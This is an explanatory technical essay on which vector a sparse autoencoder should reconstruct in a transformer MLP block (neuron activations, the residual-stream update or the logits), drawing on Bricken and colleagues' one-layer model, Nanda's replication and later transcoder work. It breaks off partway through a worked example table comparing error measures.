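# What a sparse autoencoder should reconstruct in a transformer MLP block: neuron activations, the residual-stream update or the logits

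## The MLP block, its outputs and the sparse autoencoder

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such networks from their internal numbers. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct a vector from inside the model using a few active parts, called features. Researchers then try to describe what each feature represents, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence.

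A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained to reconstruct the activations of an MLP block's neurons, the update that the block adds to the residual stream, or the effect of that update on the logits. Simple equations link these quantities, but a good reconstruction of one can still give a poor approximation of another.

### One token through the block

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer and found that its MLP block helps predict "19" after "COVID-", although attention alone could in principle have made this prediction.

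At the position of the last token the model holds a vector r, the residual stream. It is a running sum: the embedding of the token (the vector that the model looks up for it at the start) plus everything that the blocks so far have added. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum after layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention block's contribution and m the MLP block's. The MLP block reads the stream once attention has added its part, and computes m in three steps:

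x = norm(r)

h = σ(W_in x + b_in)

m = W_out h

The normalisation brings the stream to a standard size. W_in then takes one weighted sum of x for each neuron, and the nonlinearity σ acts on each sum separately; ReLU, the simplest choice, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The results are the neuron activations h. Each neuron has its own column in W_out, and the update m is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. (Some models add a constant bias at the end, which plays no part in what follows.)

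Most current models use a gated version, which applies two matrices to x to get g = W_gate x and u = W_up x. Each neuron's activation is then the product h_i = σ(g_i) u_i. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call these products the layer's neurons. The rest of the chain is unchanged, except that W_out is usually called W_down.

The hidden layer is wider than the residual stream, often by a factor of four. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has a stream of 768 dimensions, 3,072 neurons in each MLP block and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the stream has 128 dimensions and the MLP has 512 neurons. W_out in that model maps 512 dimensions to 128, so its null space, the set of activation vectors it maps to zero, has at least 384 dimensions. Two activation vectors whose difference lies in the null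 space produce the same update.

Later layers take only r as input. They depend on h only through m, which reaches them summed with the embedding and every other block's output. A later block can therefore use this MLP's output only by reading the directions of r that the MLP wrote to.

After the last layer the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token:

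logits = W_U norm(r_final)

A softmax converts these into probabilities. If we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, the logits are linear in the stream, so they split into one contribution per block. Our MLP contributes W_U m, up to that scale. This is the logit update, and for the text "COVID-" it should be high at "19". It covers only the direct path. The MLP's update to the stream also changes the inputs to later blocks, and so their outputs, and these indirect paths pass through further nonlinearities. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it has no later blocks, so they could follow a direction in activation space through W_out, a linearised normalisation and W_U to see which tokens' logits it raises.

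### Neurons, superposition and the privileged basis

Many of the block's neurons, the obvious parts to split it into, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One of the 512 neurons in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer rather little about the text from its activity.

How mixed a neuron's responses look depends on which activations one examines. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their strongest activations but respond to several when weaker activations are included. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Neurons scored about as well as learned features on a test of coherence when the samples came from their top activations, but worse when the samples came from the whole range.

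The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that very small networks trained on made-up features do this when each feature is rarely active. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works out the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number s = f₁ − f₂ and read back as ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). The readout is perfect unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and s is 0, just as if neither were on. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this failure happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand tokens for p = 0.01. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each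 feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Three feature directions at 120° to each other fit in a plane and can be read back exactly if only one feature is active at a time. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged five features in a plane as a pentagon. In a space of n dimensions, the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with n. But features stored this way interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference is manageable only while few features are active together, and the same sparsity gives an outside method a chance of separating the features again.

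Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not overlap, and a rotation separates them. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on in both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

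The rotation example raises the question of when a single coordinate means anything. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a vector is multiplied by some invertible matrix M, and the weights that read it are multiplied by M⁻¹. If the model still computes the same function, nothing in the architecture singled out the old coordinates. This is true of word embeddings and essentially true of the residual stream, since blocks write into it and read from it through matrices. It is not true of neuron activations, as an example with two neurons shows. If their inputs to the ReLU are (1, −1), the output is (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately makes those coordinates special, so h has what the literature calls a privileged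 basis. The update m does not have one, because it has passed through W_out.

Trained models show some alignment with the coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the coordinates of r less arbitrary than the theory predicts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this alignment to the Adam optimiser, which rescales the training step separately in each dimension. But the alignment does not make the coordinates natural units of computation in the way that neurons are.

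A learned dictionary is therefore needed on h because the existing units are said to mix several meanings, and on m or r because there are no units until some method supplies them.

### The sparse autoencoder

Write v for whichever vector the SAE is to rebuild. The version of Bricken and colleagues computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (v − b_dec) + b_enc)

v̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises, on average over many tokens,

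‖v − v̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The vector f holds the feature activations and is normally much longer than v. Their main run split 512 neuron activations into 4,096 features, their largest into 131,072, and each run trained on about 8 billion activation vectors. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec must have length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

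A feature's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction). This makes sense because the row has to distinguish the feature from similar ones, while the column has to reproduce the feature's contribution.

The penalty has a side effect: it rewards smaller activations even where the right features are already active, so it biases them downwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replace it with a hard limit,

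f = TopK(W_enc (v − b_dec))

which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Squared error is then the main training loss, and the experimenter chooses the sparsity outright instead of hunting for a suitable λ.

Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger methods for finding sparse codes, partly because an iterative solver might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas one matrix and a ReLU are about as powerful as an MLP layer. Their loss also does not depend on how the model uses v afterwards. They see this as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on it. However, it also means that training does not favour the features that matter most for the output.

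### Four measures

**L0** is the average number of features active on a token. Under TopK it equals k, as long as the k largest values are not zero.

**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average vector:

FVU = E‖v − v̂‖² / E‖v − E[v]‖²

Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised mean squared error. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means one no better than the constant guess. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and dropped the rest without correction.

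**KL divergence** compares predictions. One runs the model twice, the second time with v̂ in place of v, and computes

KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

over all tokens t, where p holds the original probabilities and q the new ones. If the model gave "19" a probability of 0.9 and now gives it 0.8, and a single alternative takes up the rest, the divergence is about 0.037. FVU and KL can rank methods in opposite orders: once Shabalin and Piotrowski had trained one linear correction on top of their pruned neurons, these beat learned dictionaries on KL and still lost clearly on FVU.

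**Loss recovered** also requires putting v̂ into the model, but it looks at the loss on the real next token:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss after removing the component, usually by setting it to zero. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes, and their largest recovered 94.5%. The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Zeroing a whole residual stream increases the loss so much that even a crude reconstruction gets a high percentage.

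### Three choices behind the word "target"

The target of a decomposition is the quantity it is trained to reproduce. In the plain SAE above, the encoder takes v as input, the decoder outputs an estimate of v, and the loss compares that estimate with v. A decomposition can also use different quantities for the encoder's input, the decoder's output and the comparison in the loss.

A transcoder separates the first from the other two. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a network of the same shape as an SAE to read the block's input and predict its output, with the loss

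‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of m. An SAE on m has the answer in front of it and only needs to express it sparsely. A transcoder sees x and has to imitate the MLP's computation as well. Even "the block's input" needs pinning down, because one could read the stream before or after the normalisation; the Qwen-3 transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) read it after.

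End-to-end training measures the error at the model's output. In the form Shi and colleagues describe, the SAE reads and writes at an ordinary site, but the loss is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction in place.

| Method | Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Error measured at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on activations | h | an estimate of h | h | Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model |
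| SAE on the update | m | an estimate of m | m | the MLP-output SAEs that Arora and colleagues test on Llama 3.1 8B |
| SAE on the residual stream | r | an estimate of r | r | Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small and GPT-4 |
| Transcoder | x | an estimate of m | m | Dunefsky and colleagues |
| End-to-end SAE | the vector at a chosen site, such as r | an estimate of the same vector | the model's next-token probabilities, sometimes also later activations | the variant in the survey by Shi and colleagues |

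The residual-stream row differs from the others in scope because the stream contains the output of every earlier block. The MLP just before r may contribute nothing to a given feature in r, and an SAE trained there describes the state of the model at that depth more than it describes any one block.

An SAE could also take h as input and output an estimate ĥ, with the error measured after the output matrix, as ‖W_out(h − ĥ)‖². Mistakes in the null space of W_out would then not add to the error, while the features would still be directions over neurons. Multiplying by W_U as well would measure the error in the logit update. The choice of where to measure error changes which mistakes count, so an FVU of 0.2 on h is not equivalent to an FVU of 0.2 on m. To compare dictionaries with different targets, one has to insert each reconstruction into the model and measure the damage at a common point,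 such as the predictions.

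## Two questions about an MLP block: what it contributes and how its neurons work

Someone studying an MLP block may want to know what the function of the whole block, from x to m, contributes to the network (the contribution question) or what the function of each neuron contributes (the neuron question). Bricken and colleagues chose neuron activations as their target, and an objection to that choice depends on this distinction. Their dictionary goes a long way towards answering the contribution question, for which the update m looks like the more natural target, but it leaves the neuron question mostly open.

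### A feature list and neuron 472

Suppose someone runs their one-layer model on some text and asks what the MLP did at the last token. The dictionary supplies a list of active features. Each responds to a property of the text that a person can recognise and changes the logits in a way that fits that property. For example, one feature is active in base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) and raises the logits of fragments such as "zc" and "qn", which are likely to come next. Adding up these effects, weighted by the features' activations, gives roughly the block's logit update. The sum leaves out the rescaling in the final normalisation and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

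The answer also depends on people being able to recognise the properties. In a blinded test, a human rater gave the median feature 12 and the median neuron 0 on a rubric where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

A list drawn from 4,096 features can make sense for an update with only 128 dimensions, because the softmax after the logits can filter out interference between features. Superposition is useful only where a nonlinearity can do this filtering, and in this model only linear steps and a normalisation lie between the neuron activations and the logits. Without the softmax, the activations should therefore hold at most 512 useful features, one per neuron, and the rest would be artefacts of the SAE. To see how the softmax helps, take five tokens whose unembedding vectors have length one and form a pentagon in a plane. An update of length 10 towards one of them gives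 that token a logit of 10, its two neighbours about 3.1 and the other two about −8.1. The softmax then gives the intended token a probability of 0.998, so two dimensions are enough for five different confident predictions.

Now suppose the same person asks what neuron 472 was doing. The SAE rebuilds its activation as

h₄₇₂ ≈ b₄₇₂ + Σⱼ fⱼ D₄₇₂,ⱼ

where b₄₇₂ is the neuron's entry in the decoder bias, fⱼ is the activation of feature j and D₄₇₂,ⱼ is the neuron's entry in that feature's decoder column. Only active features count, so on a single token the sum can be short. Its terms need not have anything to do with each other, though. Decoder columns have length one, so a feature spread evenly over 512 neurons has entries of about 0.044 in size, and neuron 472 gets a small push up or down from every such feature that happens to be active. Over many texts, its behaviour becomes a long sum over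 apparently unrelated features.

How bad this is depends on how dense the decoder matrix is, and there is little evidence about that. Bricken and colleagues plotted the weights from one feature, A/1/3450, to all the neurons. Many of the weights were large, some positive and some negative. If this feature is typical, most neurons take part in a great many features. The weights from all features to one neuron could still have structure that a plot of one feature would not show, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

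Even a short, tidy sum would not explain why the neuron was active. The SAE computes its features from activations the model has already produced, so the sum shows only which patterns the neuron's activity was part of. The causes of that activity are in x and the neuron's row of W_in.

### The implementation-detail argument

One can argue that leaving neuron 472 unexplained is no great loss:

1. The block affects the rest of the network only through its update m.
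2. Anything in the activations that does not reach m therefore has no effect on the function the network computes.
3. Someone who understands m thus understands everything the block does as a component of the network, and the activations are an implementation detail.
4. So a feature decomposition should target m. A dictionary trained on h also has to account for structure that later layers never receive.

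The first step is true of the standard architecture, since m is the block's only output. The second follows from it. For example, if we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger but the update stays the same for every input. An SAE trained on h would treat the two versions differently, because the same relative error in this neuron now adds a hundred times as much to the squared error.

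However, the second step only justifies ignoring the part of h that does not affect m. The rest of h produces the update, and it is a mere detail only if we want to know what the block contributes and not how. An explanation of how the neurons work must also cover their activations.

The third step is the weakest, even for the contribution question. The block maps x to m, and a description of what the update m consists of gives little information about which inputs produce it. The list in the example fills this gap by describing the texts on which each feature is active, but these descriptions summarize examples and are not derived from the weights.

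In a deep model, the effect of an update also depends on what else is in the stream. Suppose a ReLU neuron in a later layer reads one direction of the stream, and our block adds 1 along that direction (ignoring the normalisation). The neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3 if the other blocks have added 2, but stays at 0 if they have added −2. The one-layer model largely avoids this problem. But neither gap is a reason to prefer h to m. Closing the gaps requires an account of x in one case and of the later layers in the other.

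As for the fourth step, the feature list that answered the contribution question came from an SAE trained on h. Multiplying a feature's decoder column by W_out gives the direction the feature writes to the update m, so a dictionary for h also provides one for m, with the same feature activations. A dictionary for m does not provide one for h, because m does not determine h. The argument therefore leaves h as a possible target, but it gives a reason to expect that a dictionary trained on h will waste some of its capacity. How much it wastes can only be determined by experiment.

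A related argument is that everything downstream depends on the linear combinations of neurons that W_out takes, so it would be surprising if single neurons were especially meaningful. This is a good argument about how the activations are used, but it doesn't apply to how they are computed, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

### How the neurons produce the update

What a block can compute depends on how a feature's components line up with the neurons. The post *Some additional SAE thoughts* argues that a feature entering the hidden layer needs components mostly of one sign if the nonlinearity is to make new information available to a linear reader. Two neurons are enough to see why. Let a feature of strength t reach both with weight 1, and add up their activations. The result is 2 ReLU(t), which is zero for every negative t, so the layer has done something that no linear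 map could do. Now let the feature reach them with weights 1 and −1, and read the activations back with the same weights:

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

The two halves recombine into a linear function, so the nonlinearity has no effect. (Adding the same two activations would give |t|, which is not linear, so the problem arises when a feature is read back along its own direction.) High-dimensional spaces contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, but most have about as many positive components as negative ones. The post concludes that an MLP can make good use of fewer features than the geometry alone suggests. One could not work this out from m, because m has no privileged basis.

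The nonlinearity also makes it harder to connect features across the block. Suppose we have one dictionary for the stream before the MLP and another for h. Multiplying a stream feature by W_in gives its contribution to each neuron's input, but the ReLU acts on the total. If feature A adds 1 to a neuron's input and feature B subtracts 1, A alone activates the neuron and the two together do not. The weights may be enough to find some stream features that can activate a given MLP feature on their own, but finding all the combinations that matter generally requires running the model on data too. For similar reasons, some researchers recommend tracing linear steps back past the residual stream to a privileged basis, meaning the neurons of an earlier MLP block or the input tokens.

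All this matters a good deal for the neuron question, but it is not an objection to the implementation-detail argument, because that argument does not cover how the block arrives at its update.

### Training, unfamiliar inputs and edits

The argument applies to a network with fixed weights. During training, the hidden details of an MLP can change how the network learns even when they do not change what it computes. Deep linear networks are the standard example. A single matrix can compute the same function as a product of several matrices, but the two learn differently. The same is true of the rescaled neuron. If it has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, it multiplies a positive input by ab. For an input of 1, a small step of plain gradient descent changes this product in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the second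 neuron initially learns about fifty times faster, although both compute the same function.

Training also depends on h more directly. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to m, a training step on one token changes W_out by −η g hᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This formula includes all of h, even anything that W_out currently discards, so further training can give an effect to activity that had none before. This is an important reason to look at h when predicting how a model will respond to fine-tuning. It does not contradict the argument, because the prediction is about a different set of weights.

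Unfamiliar inputs pose a more serious problem. Suppose t is a quantity in the block's input that is never negative in the text used for analysis. One block has a single neuron and writes ReLU(t). Another has the pair of neurons from above and writes ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Both write t on all the available text, but at t = −1 the first writes 0 and the second writes −1. An account of m based on that text would treat the two blocks as the same. This is a real objection to the third step, because understanding the update does not mean understanding the block if "the update" means its values on a sample. But an SAE trained on h would do no better, since the extra neuron's activation is zero throughout the sample. Finding the difference requires reading the weights or testing the block on unusual inputs. Interpretations of feature directions have a similar limit. Scaling activations by a large enough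 factor can disrupt later layers, so a direction may keep its meaning only within the range of strengths found in ordinary text.

Some edits to the weights need no knowledge of the neurons. To stop a block from writing along a direction d of length one, we can replace W_out with

W_out − d dᵀ W_out

and every future update will have no component along d. (With thousands of features in 128 dimensions, this will also take a little from many others, because their directions cannot all be perpendicular to d.) Changing the conditions under which the block writes along d is harder, and it usually means changing the incoming weights or biases of particular neurons. If neuron 472 takes part in hundreds of features, adjusting it for one of them disturbs the rest. So whether editing requires an answer to the neuron question depends on the edit, and an edit that requires one gives us a reason to ask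 that question without making m a worse description of what the block contributes.

### What an answer has to include

To answer the contribution question, one needs to describe the parts of the update, which inputs make the block write each part, and how each part affects the later layers or, in a one-layer model, the logits. One also needs to measure how much the description misses, for instance as a KL divergence. None of this requires understanding the neurons. Two blocks with different neurons get the same answer if they turn every input into the same update.

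Answering the neuron question requires more detail about the inside of the block. For neuron 472, we would have to say which properties of x raise or lower its input, where its threshold lies, what its outgoing weights add to the update, and which other neurons strengthen or cancel that addition. A good test would be to predict, before running the model, how deleting the neuron or altering its weights changes the update on various texts. Someone could pass this test for neuron 472 and still not know why the block raises the logit of "19" after "COVID-", if that effect is spread over hundreds of other neurons.

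## Neuron activations as the target

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues called a one-layer transformer with an MLP perhaps the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. Their team had earlier analysed a one-layer model with attention but no MLP by rewriting its equations to eliminate some hidden vectors. The MLP activations h cannot be eliminated this way, because the ReLU between W_in and W_out prevents the two matrices from being combined into one. The paper therefore describes the MLP activations as the ones "we can't avoid needing to decompose".

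If we ignore the rescaling in the final normalisation, the block's logit update is (W_U W_out) h, so we can multiply the two matrices once and work without m. That is a good reason to start from h in this model. It does not show that h better describes what the block contributes, because m also comes after the ReLU, and an explanation of m would have to deal with the same nonlinearity.

### Design and criteria

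The team trained two transformers, A and B, that differed only in their random seeds, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They ran these models on 40 million passages, recorded h at 250 positions in each, and trained each SAE on the resulting vectors without repeating any. The smallest dictionary had 512 features, one per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features from a run called A/1.

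Some features stop activating during training, so at four points the team reset these dead features to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 features in A/1 did not activate on any of 100 million test examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The team excluded both groups from its later tests, so the results below describe the other 3,636.

The paper sets three criteria for a decomposition that is useful for interpretation:

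1. People can describe the conditions under which each feature is active, and the description holds on varied text.
2. People can describe what each feature does to later computation, and this fits the conditions in which it is active.
3. Together the features account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the loss.

None of these criteria requires explaining any neuron, even though the SAE reconstructs neuron activations. They fit the question of what the MLP block contributes much better than the question of what its neurons represent.

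### What the tests found

The team chose a few features whose contexts a formula can recognise and examined them in detail. Feature A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share falls to 25% where the feature is barely active and rises to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" five times, and each time another Arabic feature was active.

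As an independent check, the team subtracted the feature's contribution from h and ran the rest of the model. This made the Arabic tokens that followed less likely. They also held features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those features.

These features were easy cases, as the authors say themselves. For typical features, they compared the dictionary with the neurons in several ways:

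| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median score from a blinded human rater (maximum 14) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's average accuracy in judging which tokens the feature or neuron promotes (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest counterpart in transformer B | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The rater, one of the authors, scored 412 slices of the activation range from 162 features and neurons. For the accuracy figures, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation from sample passages and then judged unseen tokens, half of them strongly promoted and half random. The correlations compare activations on the same text, so a high value means a similar feature or neuron formed in a model with a different seed.

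Another automated test is harder to interpret. Claude used its explanations to predict activations on new passages, and did better for features than for neurons. But the team also trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights, and its median feature scored higher on this test than the median feature in A/1. Many of the shuffled model's features respond to a single token, which makes them easy to predict. A good score can thus come from regularities in the text unrelated to what the model learned. The test on promoted tokens does not have this problem, since the shuffled model's features scored at chance on it.

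For the third criterion, the team measured loss recovered, with h set to zero as the baseline. The figures were 79% for A/1 and 94.5% for the largest dictionary. The team considers these overestimates, because a model without its only MLP is an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, they got similarly high figures by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. Loss recovered also rises with every feature that helps the reconstruction, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

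### Nanda's replication

Bricken and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, ran a replication on an open-source one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and a different nonlinearity, GELU. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate. After setting aside very rarely active features, he informally checked eight and could interpret six, including one for words in title case.

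More than half of the features in Nanda's dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had encoder rows pointing in almost the same direction. On one input, 95% of them were active at once, but their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. The same encoder direction appeared in a second SAE trained with another random seed, which suggests that the direction reflects something in the transformer, but Nanda could not work out what. When he trained an SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to this direction, a new cluster of rare features formed along a different direction.

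One proposed explanation is that these features are dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless feature to be active as rarely as possible, and the best direction for this may be the same for all of them. That would explain why the encoder rows are similar but the decoder columns are not, and why the direction recurs across seeds. But if the features were dying, they should become active ever more rarely, and Nanda saw them become active more often late in training. Without the cluster, his reconstruction score dropped only from 92% to 91%.

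### The decoder matrix by column and by row

A feature in A/1 is a pattern over the 512 neurons, given by its decoder column. For the Arabic feature, this column has 27 entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. A random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12 such entries, so the pattern is somewhat concentrated, but it still involves many neurons. No single neuron matches this feature. When the team searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found it once.

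Even the largest entry in a column can be misleading. In the column of a feature for DNA sequences, neuron 227 has the highest weight, yet none of the neuron's top examples contains DNA. This may be because neurons' activations differ in scale, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron mainly represents that feature.

Most columns in Nanda's replication were spread out in this way. He squared the entries of each column and measured what share of the total came from the largest few, leaving out the cluster of rare features. About 4% of the features depended mostly on one neuron, and another 4% on two to ten. In the remaining 92%, the top ten of the 2,048 neurons accounted for less than 35% of the total. This surprised him because only a few neurons are active on any one input, and he had expected single neurons or small groups to make useful features.

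The cut-off is crude, though, because a column just below it is still far from uniform. Nanda also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest, and found it well above that of random directions for almost all features. So the neuron basis still matters in most columns, even though ten neurons rarely account for a column. He could not rule out that the true features are sparser and that the SAE adds noise to them. Some of the weight also lies in directions that W_out discards.

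Each row instead gives the weights of all features on one neuron. If every column had as many large entries as the Arabic one, the average neuron would have weights of at least 0.1 from 27 × 4,096 / 512 = 216 features, plus many smaller weights. To describe neuron 472 in terms of features, we would first need to know what those 216 features respond to and which of them tend to be active together.

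The negative entries are another difficulty. A ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero, so a negative contribution can only cancel a positive one from the bias or another feature. Suppose neuron 472 is inactive on some token because its input was not above zero. The SAE might reconstruct that zero as a bias of 0.2, plus 0.5 from one feature, minus 0.7 from another. The sum is correct, but the network did not compute the zero this way.

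Nanda finds a single-meaning neuron fairly easy to think about, because it adds up evidence for something and becomes active past a threshold. He thinks this account might extend to a feature made of up to ten neurons, but he has no comparable one for dense features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski later found some features that do consist of a few neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, two features respond to the token "red". Four neurons approximate their decoder directions with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the best single neuron. One of the neurons responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". This is consistent with features being combinations of polysemantic neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski don't offer a way to understand combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

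These two features come from a transcoder, so their directions are in the residual stream, and the comparison is with the neurons' columns in W_out, not with weights over h. Counting features can also understate the role of simple ones. In another transcoder for that layer from the same study, only 8.9% of the features matched a single neuron, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. Nanda's percentages weight rare and common features equally, so the dense 92% could make up a smaller share of the features active on a typical token.

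This makes h a reasonable target for questions about the layer's activity as a whole. With A/1, one can ask whether that activity reflects Arabic script at some token, how strongly, which logits this raises and how the predictions change without it. A dictionary for h also makes it easy to see which neurons a feature involves, while a dictionary for m does not show this directly. It remains unclear what a given neuron is for and how W_in and the input produce a feature's pattern. The number of features still missing is also unknown, because larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer ones.

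### The sites that later autoencoders used

Few of the better-known dictionaries since 2023 reconstruct h. A month before Bricken and colleagues published, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already concentrated on the residual stream and reported only mixed success with the MLP. Many MLP features were easier to interpret than neurons, but outside the early layers most of the dictionary could be dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to interpret, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons. A/1 had few dead features, which suggests that the problem came at least partly from training rather than the target, although the models were different.

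The number of parameters may also have been a reason not to reconstruct h in large models. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. The residual stream is narrower, so a dictionary with the same number of features needs fewer parameters.

Gao and colleagues trained on the residual stream three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. The company Goodfire made a similar choice for Llama 3.1 8B. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which uses Goodfire's SAE, describes a dictionary of 65,536 features for the residual stream at layer 19. The 13 open-source transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared in October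 2026 also all write to the residual stream. Work on circuits has moved in the same direction, and Arora and colleagues complain that it no longer includes MLP activations even as a baseline.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) might seem to support the move. They used Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, to find what the models use to recall facts. Removing the most active features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly a tenth more than removing features at a site they call "MLP activations". Features from the two sites were about equally easy to interpret.

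This is weak evidence against h. The label "MLP activations" is loose and may not refer to h. The residual stream includes the output of every earlier block, so removing a feature there can remove the contributions of more than one block. Chen and colleagues also set the chosen features to zero and put the SAE's reconstruction into the model, which can add reconstruction error to the measured effect. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activations.

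## The residual-stream update as the target

An SAE trained on the update m reconstructs a shorter vector than one trained on the neuron activations h. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, m has 128 numbers per token and h has 512. The training loss also penalizes errors differently, because some errors in h hardly change m and others change it a great deal.

### How each target weighs an error

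Let e = ĥ − h be the error in a reconstruction of the activations. Since m = W_out h, this error changes the update by W_out e. Along the direct path it changes the logits by W_U W_out e, if we ignore the final normalisation. The squared error is therefore

on the activations: eᵀ e

on the update: eᵀ W_outᵀ W_out e

on the logit update: eᵀ W_outᵀ W_Uᵀ W_U W_out e

If e is the error in the neuron activations, the squared error on the activations is eᵀe, which weights all directions equally. The squared error on the update is eᵀ W_outᵀ W_out e, so W_outᵀ W_out determines how much an error in each direction counts. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the neurons' columns in W_out, so an error in a neuron counts more if that neuron writes strongly to the residual stream. The off-diagonal entries are dot products between columns, which let errors in different neurons add up or cancel.

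The effect on the predictions follows yet another rule. Let δ(t) be the change in the logit of token t, and p(t) its original probability. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is exactly

KL = ln Σ p(t) exp(δ(t)) − Σ p(t) δ(t)

and for small changes this is close to half the variance of δ under the original probabilities:

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(t) (δ(t) − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σ p(t) δ(t)

The variance leaves out the average change δ̄ because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

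A block with three neurons, a two-dimensional residual stream and a three-token vocabulary shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose W_out has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), W_U has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model initially assigns each token a probability of ⅓.

| Error e | Squared error on activations | On the update | On the logit update | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
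| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
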